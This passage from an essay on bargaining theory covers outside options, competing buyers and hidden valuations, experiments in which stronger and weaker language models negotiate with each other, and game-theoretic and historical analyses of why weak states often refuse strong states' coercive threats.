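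Negotiating can also change each party's alternatives. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel modelled a case in which each offer improves the other party's outside option, as might happen if B could show A's offer to a rival. A generous offer then gives B a reason to leave. To avoid this, the parties begin with offers that neither takes seriously and agree only after a delay. If they would lose little enough by leaving, they may prefer to leave immediately.

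### Competing buyers and hidden values

So far the outside option has been a fixed sum, but often it is another person who will also bargain. Suppose a seller has one object, which is worth 10 to one buyer and 7 to another. The outside option principle predicts that patient players will trade at 7. The seller could get 5 by bargaining with the first buyer alone, but can get more by threatening to sell to the second, who would pay up to 7. If the second buyer valued the object at only 3, the price would be 5.

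Abreu and Manea (2026), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, show that competition makes this prediction much less secure. The prediction holds if the players' strategies depend only on the current situation. But if strategies can also depend on past offers and refusals, the seller can get any price from half the first buyer's value to all of it, here from 5 to 10. The parties may also waste time, or the object may go to the buyer who values it less.

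Abreu and Manea then look for assumptions that rule out these outcomes but still let players take account of the past. One is that a failed negotiation with a buyer should not greatly raise the odds that the seller later trades with that buyer rather than the other. Another is that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Together these restore the principle. They seem reasonable, but they concern what people expect of each other, and the right to refuse and make counter-offers does not guarantee that they hold.

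An outside option can hurt the party that has it. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) models a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. A buyer with a low valuation can show this by responding slowly. Keen buyers lose more from delay because they have more to gain from the purchase, so a long enough wait is hard for them to imitate. They therefore accept the seller's offer immediately.

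If the seller can stop bargaining and sell the good on the open market, a buyer who waits too long may lose it, so a low-valuation buyer can no longer use a long delay to show that its valuation is low. If all keen buyers still accepted at once, even a short delay would convince the seller that a buyer had a low valuation, and a keen buyer would be tempted to wait briefly for a better price. So keen buyers can't all accept immediately, and the seller ends up worse off than if it had been unable to leave. A promise not to use the open market would help this seller if the buyer believed it.

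### What an alternative is worth to unequal parties

Suppose A, the stronger party, and B are dividing 10 units. A has an alternative worth 7, and B has none. They are equally patient, and each can leave only after refusing an offer. A gets about 7, the minimum its alternative guarantees, and B gets about 3, which is all that the two gain by agreeing instead of letting A leave. If A demands 8, B can refuse, because A would do better to settle for slightly more than 7 than to take its alternative.

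That minimum can still leave B with very little. If A's alternative is worth 9.5, B is left with half a unit. If it is worth as much as the whole prize, B has nothing that A needs, and A is in much the same position as a party that can take the prize without B's consent.

B's alternative sets a minimum for B, just as A's does for A, so it has no effect on the talks if bargaining would already bring B more. Improving it from 1 to 4 does nothing for a B who is bargaining with an equal and can expect 5. But a modest alternative can help B a lot against a much more patient opponent. In the earlier case, where A loses 10 per cent and B loses 50 per cent by waiting a round, B gets only 0.9 units if A proposes first. With an alternative worth 3, B would do better to leave than to accept that, so A would have to offer 3, more than triple B's original share.

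A strong party may also be able to improve its alternatives by making weak parties compete. Abreu and Manea (2024), in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, study a seller who can bargain with one buyer while using another, who would otherwise go without, as an outside option. Each sale leaves fewer goods, so the next buyer in line becomes the new and better alternative. The seller can extract the full surplus from each buyer in this sequence.

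Even a seller with enough goods for everyone may gain by creating scarcity through a commitment to leave some of the remaining buyers out. Within the broad class of commitments that Abreu and Manea consider, the best one excludes a single buyer without fixing in advance which one. Each buyer can still refuse, but risks being the one left out by doing so. The same results hold for a single buyer who faces several sellers.

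## Language models of unequal strength negotiating with each other

The alternating-offers model assumes that both parties work out the consequences of every offer without error, so neither is the better negotiator. Real negotiators differ in skill, but the effect of skill alone is hard to measure in people, because someone who bargains well may also be richer or more patient. It is easier to measure with language models, because a researcher can give a stronger model (A) and a weaker one (B) the same goods, similar instructions and the same right to walk away.

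### A poor share and a bad deal

Suppose B is selling a bicycle that cost it $40, and A would pay up to $100. At a price of $45, B gets only $5 of the $60 surplus, but this is still better than no deal. At $35, B loses $5 by agreeing.

If B refuses every price below $40, it can't lose money, however clever A is. But this rule doesn't help B get $70 instead of $45. It also works only if B knows its own costs, compares them correctly with the offer, and then refuses when the offer is too low.

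### Cars, electronics and houses

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over 50 products, spanning cars, electronic devices and real estate. They gave both sides the product's real retail price, but gave only the buyer its budget and only the seller the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer could accept, reject or keep negotiating, and they instructed both sides to reject any price that broke their limit. They counted negotiations that reached 30 rounds as rejections.

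To measure what a weak model costs its user, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
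| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

These percentages understate the effect on the seller's profit, because they are shares of the whole price and the seller has to cover its cost first. A Toyota Camry in the dataset has a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596. If the average discounts applied to it, DeepSeek-R1 would make about $3,750 by selling it to another copy of itself, but GPT-3.5 would make about $715 by selling it to DeepSeek-R1. As the buyer, GPT-3.5 would pay about $840 more than DeepSeek-R1.

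Weak sellers probably lose more than weak buyers because haggling starts from the retail price. A buyer who gets no discount pays only about 6.5 per cent more than a strong buyer, while a strong buyer can talk a weak seller most of the way down to its cost.

Zhu and colleagues chose their strong and weak models by how well they had negotiated, so the table shows the size of the gap but not its cause. They also found that negotiating scores correlated strongly (0.93) with scores on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that general ability helps. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) offers less support for this view, because larger models did better within Google's Gemini family but not consistently across all the models tested.

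### Real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which copies of Claude, the company's language model, traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals without consulting the employees. An agent could turn down an offer and look for another trading partner.

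Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each around an eighth of the average price of about $20. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when they sold to Haiku and $18.63 when they sold to Opus, but this larger gap is not adjusted for differences in the goods.

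The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items in the run that counted. Anthropic does not report how many conversations failed, but Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents, so people with the weaker model also missed some trades.

The people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. A person who can't tell that their agent got them a poor share has no reason to refuse the deal or change agents.

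### Skill compared with patience

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on a problem with a theoretical solution. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is likely to be high or low. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Neither has an outside option, so both get nothing if they fail to agree.

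When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to its smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 made $931 on average and GPT-5-mini got 35 per cent of the surplus. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini made $680 as the seller and GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent of the surplus as the buyer. All 480 of these negotiations ended in agreement. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out longer, for 2.46 rounds on average compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini.

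Liang and Xu also told both agents how much value each would lose by waiting a round. The size of these losses affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. In this set of pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 per cent when the seller was much more patient to about 67 per cent when the buyer was. The more patient side got more, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the language models stayed closer to an even split than the theory predicts, as people often do.

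A model that is strong in general can still bargain badly. Liang and Xu paired the most advanced models they had from three companies. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the surplus, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 per cent.

### Holding out and losing the deal

If holding out helps A, B might hold out too, and then both risk ending up with nothing. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and got 24.3 per cent of the surplus. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded little as a seller and got 72.6 per cent, but its deal completion rate of 91.7 per cent was the lowest of any advanced model in that role. Even if the 72.6 per cent covers only completed deals, the average is still about 67 per cent when failed deals count as zero, so holding out was worth the lost deals against those opponents.

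Negotiating agents can also be too aggressive. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, in which people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. One agent, instructed to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, struggled to claim value for itself because other agents walked away so often. The right to refuse restrained an aggressive party, much as it restrains proposers in the ultimatum game.

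Models do not always make much use of the right to refuse a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses and bargained with simulated suppliers. Of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. The models also abandoned about a tenth of the negotiations they opened partway through the year. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 per cent of the available bargaining range. Kimi K2.6 kept 60 per cent, little more than the 50 per cent it would have kept by accepting the first quote.

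### Accepting a deal worse than none

In all the losses described so far, B still does better than if it had refused. But weak models also accept deals they should turn down. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 per cent of its negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent of those as a seller. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7 and 0.5 per cent.

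Zhu and colleagues tested five buyer budgets, one of which was 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both sides and the only correct result was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B still sold below cost in almost 18.5 per cent of these cases. Weak buyers with low budgets tended to keep haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller stated a final price that they couldn't afford.

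A limit can also be too high. When the budget was 20 per cent above the retail price, some buyers told the seller how much they had and then agreed to pay more than retail. Their instruction to refuse did not stop them because the price was within budget. A real shopper could probably have bought the product elsewhere at the retail price, so refusing would have been better.

Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted a loss for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest group in none. Each model played against a copy of itself, so these mistakes happened without a more capable opponent. The two worst models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, were the only ones that could not work through a problem at length before answering. They were also the oldest, so it is unclear whether their age or this limitation explains the result.

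About four fifths of these mistakes were by buyers who overestimated their revenue. If q is the quantity and T the payment, the seller's profit is T − 30q, which is easy to check. The buyer's expected profit is

60 × E[min(D, q)] − T,

where D is the uncertain demand and E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. Suppose that demand follows a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. A buyer who orders 80 units can't sell more than 80 when demand is high, but sells fewer when it is low, so it can expect to sell only about 76. Its expected revenue is about $4,560. A buyer who multiplies 80 by $60 gets $4,800, and may accept a payment of $4,700 that will lose it about $140 on average.

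A program that checks the arithmetic can block such a contract, and Liang and Xu recommend using one with weaker models. Training can also help. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a GPT-5.4 seller. One model exceeded its price limit 32.4 per cent of the time, while a mid-sized model that had been rewarded for good results in practice negotiations never did.

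### Knowing that a deal is bad and refusing it

A language model can recognise a bad deal and still accept it. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which includes negotiations between copies of GPT-5.1, an agent first judged that a price of 55 would bring it a gain, then noted that 41.4 − 55 is negative, and a safeguard had to block the trade. Of 13 decisions to accept an unprofitable offer, 11 came with a written explanation in which the model recommended rejection. In the other two, the model mistook the offer for a profitable one.

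Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, more directly studied the readiness to refuse. In 1,049 games among 15 agents, one agent held $100 and another tried to raise money from it for a cause, without threats or deception. The holder was told to keep as much as possible but could donate or invest if it thought this reasonable. It received nothing fixed in return, so it could protect its money without difficult arithmetic.

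The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much it gave away, while the identity of the agent asking for money explained only 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent. Holders that refused the first request usually lost little, but holders whose first gift was more than $50 went on to give everything in 95 per cent of games.

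Sadab and colleagues then changed this behaviour by training one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone and almost never turns down a request. After training, it gave away 84 per cent of its money as a holder, up from 12 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained an even smaller model to imitate two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. When they also trained its opponent to ask more effectively, the small model still lost only about 2 per cent. A small model can therefore resist a skilled persuader if it is ready enough to refuse. This is easier when there is nothing to gain by agreeing. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would also miss good deals.

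Knowing about a good alternative may not help either. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) told models in some negotiations that the seller had a strong alternative and little time pressure, and in others that it had a weak alternative and a lot of time pressure. Seven of the eight median prices were the same in both cases. In the eighth, the median price was higher for the seller in the weaker position.

### Instructions, newer models and small stakes

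Better instructions might make up for a weaker model, but the evidence is mixed. Some participants in Anthropic's market asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for those participants' higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. But Vaccaro and colleagues' competition shows that detailed instructions can matter. The winning agent prepared for each negotiation by, among other things, setting the point at which it would walk away.

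Most of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested are now old. The newer models that Liang and Xu tested accept bad deals much less often, though GPT-5.1 still accepted some. Unequal shares have persisted more, appearing with GPT-5.2 and in the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. This makes sense because a model can learn to reject every loss-making offer regardless of its opponent, but its share still depends on how strong it is relative to that opponent.

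The goods and money in these experiments were simulated, except in Anthropic's markets. In Project Deal the median price was $12, and neither the agents nor their owners had much to lose if a negotiation failed. A party that badly needs an agreement may find it harder to walk away, even if its model identifies an offer as poor.

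## Strong states that threaten weak ones

In the cases so far, the worst that could happen to B for refusing was getting nothing from A. When a strong state threatens to attack a weak one unless it hands over territory or changes a policy, the weak state can fare much worse by refusing.

### Nash's threat game

Nash extended his theory of bargaining to threats by describing a game with two stages. In the first, each party chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. In the second, each knows the other's threat and demands a share of the prize. The threats set the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the prize according to the Nash solution. Nash derived this solution both from a list of conditions, as in his first paper, and from a model of the negotiation.

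Suppose that A and B have 10 units to divide and can pay each other in money. If a and b are what they would get after carrying out their threats, A's share x maximises

(x − a)(10 − x − b), which gives x = 5 + (a − b)/2.

Without threats, the disagreement payoffs a and b are both 0 and the split is 5:5. If A can threaten to do something that would make A lose 1 unit and B lose 6, the disagreement point becomes (−1, −6). A then gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5, without A having to carry out the threat. If the same act would make each of them lose 6, the split stays at 5:5. A party gains from a threat only if the other party's loss would be larger than its own, and the gain grows with the difference.

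B can make threats too. If B could make A lose 4 units by losing 2 itself, the disagreement point would become (−5, −8), and B's share would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. But if B had to lose 4 to make A lose 2, making the threat would reduce B's share to 1.5, so B would do better not to make it.

A large enough threat can push B's payoff below zero. If carrying out the threat would make A lose 1 unit and B lose 16, A gets 12.5 units, so B gives up all 10 units and another 2.5 of its own.

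These results assume that A must carry out its threat. If A could choose not to, the threat would not be credible, so the disagreement point would return to (0,0) and the split to 5:5. If both states think there is an even chance that A would follow through, the disagreement point is (−0.5, −3) and A gets 6.25.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can make contracts. States deal with each other repeatedly, but no court makes them keep their word. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, notes that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make a sincere threat but change their minds when the time comes to carry it out.

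### Threats since 1918

If the ability to hurt the other side were all that mattered, strong states would usually get what they demand from weak ones. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases that bear on this. In each, one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of land, and threatened military force if it did not. Schelling called threats meant to make the other side do something "compellent", to distinguish them from "deterrent" threats, which are meant to stop it from acting. Sechser left out deterrent threats and threats that states made to each other during a war.

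The targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. The stronger the challenger was, the less often they did so:

| Position of the challenger | Threats | Targets that complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

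Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But Sechser did not adjust them for what the challengers wanted or whom they threatened. He also counted a threat as a failure if the target met only some of the demands. By this measure, a state that demands ten islands and gets six has failed, even though it gained more than a state that succeeded by getting the one island it demanded.

The nuclear figures provide little evidence about threats to use nuclear weapons, because only one of the six successes by challengers with a nuclear advantage, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956, could plausibly have involved their use. Sechser also cites a study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal that reached the opposite conclusion, that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

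Major powers made more than half of the threats, mostly against minor powers, which could not hope to win a war. Yet the minor powers often refused.

### Fear of the next demand

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) offers an explanation based on reputation. Suppose A demands land worth 3 units to B, and B would lose 5 units by going to war. If this were their only dispute ever, B should give up the land. But B may fear that giving in will show A that it is an easy target. If B expects that it would then lose another 4 units to later demands, and that fighting would prevent those demands, then yielding means losing 7 units in all. B does better to fight, even if it is sure to be defeated.

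A can still avoid a war if it understands B's position. It could demand land worth only 0.5, so that B would lose 4.5 in total by yielding. Or it could demand the full 3 and give B something worth 2.5 in return. B would accept either deal, even though it cares about its reputation.

A's demand can fail when A underestimates what B fears. If A puts B's loss of reputation at 1 unit when it is really 4, A will expect B to accept the original demand, because 3 plus 1 is less than 5. B refuses, and they fight. Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely. One possible reason is that a stronger A could demand more in future, so B has more to fear and A has more to compensate for. If A guesses only half of what B fears, it will be off by 4 when the true figure is 8, but by only 1 when it is 2.

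Sechser's example is the crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. To protect Leningrad against a German attack, Stalin demanded a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, a new border in Karelia, and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns made counter-offers, and Stalin softened his demands at several points, but he would not accept what they offered. At one stage his negotiators pointed to an island on a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns would perhaps give it up. The Finns realised that the Soviets were trying to find out how much they would concede, and refused to cooperate. Stalin expected his army to win easily, and he attacked on 30 November.

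### When strength makes failure affordable

*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* (Sechser 2018) sets out a later model in which A's threats can fail even though A makes no mistake. B owns something worth 10 units. A demands part of it, and if B refuses, they fight a war in which the winner takes everything. War is therefore both a punishment and a way for A to take the prize without B's consent.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over 10 units, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost it 1 unit. A doesn't know whether B is tough, in which case the war would cost B 1 unit, or weak, in which case it would cost B 3. A tough B can expect 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3 units from fighting, so it will give up as much as 7 to avoid a war. A weak B can expect only 10 × 0.4 − 3 = 1 unit, so it will give up as much as 9.

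A can demand 7 and be sure of getting it. Or it can demand 9, which a weak B will accept and a tough B will refuse. A refusal leaves A with a war worth 5 to it. If t is the chance that B is tough, demanding 9 brings A an average of

9(1 − t) + 5t = 9 − 4t,

which is more than 7 when t is less than one half. An A that thinks B is probably weak will therefore take the risk, and sometimes it will have a war on its hands.

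The prospect of a second dispute makes refusal more valuable to B. Suppose there is an even chance of one, also over something worth 10. If a weak B gives up 9 in the first dispute, A learns that B is weak and will demand 9 again. B keeps 1 unit now and can expect half a unit later, or 1.5 in all. If B fights instead, A takes it for a tough B and demands only 7 next time. B gets 1 unit from the war and can expect half of 3 later, or 2.5 in all. So a weak B that would have accepted a demand for 9 in a single dispute now refuses it. To get B to yield, A has to lower its first demand to 8, which leaves B as well off as fighting would.

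For the same reason, A would get more from this demand if it could promise not to make any others. Schelling similarly wrote in *Arms and Influence* that any coercive threat needs a corresponding assurance.

A takes more risk when it is stronger. Suppose A were weaker, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, a war cost of 3, and the ability to do only half as much damage to B. It would demand the larger amount only if the chance of facing a tough B were below 22 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the stronger A. A strong A loses less by going to war and gains more by finding out which kind of B it faces, because the amounts that a weak and a tough B will give up are further apart. If A is equally likely to start with any belief about B, its first threat fails 12.5 per cent of the time when it is strong and about 2.5 per cent when it is weak.

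So strong states may fail more often because, in this model, they can risk refusal and still expect to come out ahead. In the example, the strong A takes far more from B than the weak A could. A high rate of refusal therefore doesn't show that refusing protects weak states well.

In the model, a reputation for toughness can help B even when B gives in. If A already believes that B is probably tough, A demands only 7, and B accepts whether or not it is tough. A historian who looked only at the outcome would see B give in and miss that its reputation had saved it 2 units. Giving in doesn't damage that reputation, because a tough B would also accept a demand of 7.

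Some direct evidence suggests that states refuse because they expect more demands. In another study, which Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro describe, Sechser found that targets resisted more often when the challenger was close by, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project its power further. All three make future demands more likely. But some should also make the current threat more believable, and Sechser accepts that his data can't prove what the targets were thinking.

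### Promises that a strong state can't make

A threat works by giving the weak state a choice. If the strong state will attack whatever the weak state does, the weak state has no reason to give anything up first. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that scholars have concentrated on whether targets believe threats and have neglected whether they believe the accompanying assurances that they won't be punished if they comply.

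Suppose again that A demands something worth 3 units and that an attack would cost B 5. Let s be the chance that A attacks if B refuses, and r the chance that it attacks even if B complies. Complying costs B 3 + 5r on average, and refusing costs it 5s. B should therefore comply only if

s − r is greater than 0.6.

If s is 0.9 and r is 0.1, B complies. If A becomes so powerful that s rises to 1 and r to 0.5, B refuses, even though A is now certain to attack in response. This differs from Sechser's explanation, in which B fights to discourage later demands. For Cebul and colleagues, B may refuse simply because it thinks A will come back whatever B does.

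They tested part of this theory in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. The participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later pressed for more. The participants then said how likely China was to act against American forces if the United States refused and if it agreed, and how firmly the United States should resist.

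Greater Chinese power made the threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale and the assurance about 0.18 points less credible. On balance, it made people slightly less willing to resist. A record of keeping to the deal with Vietnam made the assurance 0.34 points more credible without making the threat less credible, and it reduced people's willingness to resist by about 13 per cent.

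The survey therefore supports the claim that power undermines assurances, but not the claim that it makes threats fail more often overall. Cebul and colleagues suggest that power could have that effect when people already find a threat highly credible, because more power would then add little credibility and could still weaken the assurance. Their participants thought China's threat was only about as likely as not to be genuine. They were also citizens of a superpower deciding about islands that another country administers, so their position was very different from Finland's in 1939.

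Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. Years earlier his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, had complained that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it complied with weapons inspections. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, which any ruler who later receives such an assurance can take into account.

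A strong state could try to solve the problem by building a reputation for restraint. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and bound Germany to treaties to show that it wanted nothing more. This helped delay an alliance between Russia and France for several decades. The method takes time, and it works only as long as later leaders keep to it.

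### Threats that cost little to make

Another explanation is that strong states' threats reveal little about how much they care about the issue. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States has so reduced the burden of using force, through professional soldiers, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money, that threatening it no longer shows determination. Only a state that cares a great deal about an issue will make a risky threat, but when a threat carries almost no risk or burden, a state that hardly cares can make it too.

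Chamberlain counted 19 American threats and found that 55 per cent succeeded during the Cold War, when using force was more expensive, and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of the six Cold War successes. There is no evidence that a nuclear ultimatum of 1953 reached China. In 1970, breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, rather than American ships, stopped Syria's tanks. The agreement North Vietnam signed after the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972 was almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. If these three cases are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent. Even on Chamberlain's count, 19 cases are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the two periods.

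Sechser also finds the argument odd. If using force requires so little sacrifice from the United States, its enemies should have no reason to doubt that it will do so. Chamberlain replies that they doubt its staying power, and expect it to drop a few bombs and go home. But to Sechser this suggests that the sacrifice is still too great, because force could mean a long ground war. When President Obama said in 2011 that he would not send ground troops to Libya, Gaddafi learned the limit of the force the United States was willing to use.

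I think this objection is right that bombing and invasion are different threats, and that B needs to know which one A is making. In Nash's game, the United States could easily carry out a threat that would lower B's payoff by 2 units, but not one that would lower it by 20. If B is defending something worth 5 units, it will refuse under the first threat, however credible that threat is.

Sechser's larger dataset fits the idea of costly signals better. Targets complied fully in half of cases when challengers moved troops or held military exercises to back up a threat, and in 12.5 per cent when they didn't. But states don't choose at random when to mobilise. Glick-Unterman (2020), in *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, points out that by the time a state uses costly signals, its threat may already be likely to fail, and it may be mobilising to prepare for a war or to justify one.

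### Demands that B can't survive

A may also ask for too much. According to its publisher's description, *Coercion, Survival and War* (Haun 2015) covers 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states. The United States chose coercion in 23 of them, and coercion failed about half of the time, most often because the demands threatened the weak state's survival.

The publisher of *Coercion, Survival, and War* dates the crises from 1918 to 2003, but Haun's chapter summary puts all 30 after the Second World War. The later start is probably correct, since his introduction to the book also starts from the Second World War. The 1918 date may come from his doctoral thesis, *On death ground*, which covers great powers in general since the First World War. Haun found there that coercion had succeeded in just over half of their crises with weak states.

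According to the introduction, targets resisted American coercion in half of the cases, and half of those cases ended only with a war. If this refers to the same 23 cases, there were 11 or 12 refusals and about six wars. The challenger did better in these cases than in Sechser's data, but the figures aren't quite comparable because Haun's cases include the limited use of force as well as threats.

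A government can have reason to refuse a demand that would destroy it, even if it would probably lose the resulting war. Suppose that staying in power is worth 100 units to B's rulers, that a war would do them 3 units of harm, and that they have a 1 in 20 chance of surviving it. Fighting is then worth 100/20 − 3 = 2 units to them, and giving in is worth nothing. A can make the war more painful, but it can do only so much to rulers who already expect to lose everything. Haun writes that in 1991 Saddam preferred a ground war he had only a slim chance of winning to a concession that would have endangered both his state and his regime.

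A threat to a country's rulers does not necessarily threaten its population. The population might be much better off if the government resigned, but the government decides whether to refuse the stronger state's demands.

This explanation accounts for some of the most dramatic refusals, but probably not for most refusals. Of the 210 threats in Sechser's dataset, 123 failed, but only 23 included a demand to change the target's leaders. More than half of the threats involved territory. Losing land can also endanger a state's survival, as the Finns might have argued about their border defences, but many territorial disputes had much lower stakes.

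Haun's explanation also leaves open why a strong state would make a demand that B is bound to refuse. The strong state might not realise what the demand means to B, might prefer war to accepting a smaller concession, or might see the demand as a gamble worth taking, as in Sechser's later model.

### Which threats get made

Except for the survey about China, none of these studies assigned threats to states at random, so much of the pattern could come from differences in when states choose to threaten. A weak state that threatens a strong one risks a war it will probably lose, so it is likely to make the threat only when it has good reason to expect success, as Turkey may have had when it set out to expel British, French and Italian forces from territory it claimed in 1922 and 1923. A strong state risks less and can make threats that are less likely to succeed. If weak states threaten only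 when they have at least a 50 per cent chance of success, and strong states threaten whenever they have at least a 20 per cent chance, strong states will fail more often on average. Any particular target might still be more likely to give in to a strong state than to a weak one making the same demand.

The data may also omit some of the strongest states' successes. Sechser left out cases without an explicit demand, to be sure that both sides had understood what the challenger wanted. If a weak state guesses what its neighbour wants and hands it over before any threat is made, the case therefore doesn't appear. Sechser thinks that this matters less for compellent threats than for deterrent ones, since it is hard to hint at a demand for specific actions. The exclusion still seems likely to leave out more concessions to strong states than to weak ones.

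Other cases count as failures even though the challenger didn't want the target to comply. Sechser included threats that may have been insincere, because the targets could not have known this at the time. Some scholars believe that the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Saddam had answered. If so, we can't learn from his refusal whether he could have avoided the war.

I therefore trust the finding that weak states often refuse strong ones, since it requires only a count of cases, but not the finding that strength makes a given threat less effective. Testing that would require comparing similar demands on similar targets, which the historical data don't allow.

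### What refusing cost

Sechser counts a threat as a failure if the target didn't comply, even if the challenger then got what it wanted by force. After more than three months of fighting, Finland asked for peace and gave up more territory than the Soviets had originally demanded. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove its army out after six weeks of combat. Serbia refused to withdraw its troops from Kosovo in 1999, then withdrew them after a NATO bombing campaign and lost control of the province. The Iraqi and Libyan governments refused American demands in 2003 and 2011 and were overthrown in the wars that followed.

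Other weak states conceded less or resisted for longer. Iran took hostages at the American embassy in 1979 and refused to release them until 1981, when the American threat to use force had already faded. North Vietnam endured years of bombing and conquered South Vietnam in 1975. In *Contra Schelling*, Womack (2025) writes that Schelling could not imagine that a country he called a "third-rate adversary" would keep resisting after the United States began bombing its cities. Womack believes that coercion will work even less well in future, because states now have ties to many others and no longer depend on one of two camps. If he is right, weak states would have better outside options, though he argues from world politics in general rather than from a count of threats.

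Judging whether a state was mistaken to refuse requires knowing what would have happened if it had given in. Finland's closest comparisons are Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union also threatened in 1939. They agreed to its demands for military bases, and it annexed all three the following year. Finland refused and lost land and many lives, but remained independent. Three countries are a small sample, and Finland differed from them in size and terrain, but their fate shows that the Finns had reason to expect further demands.

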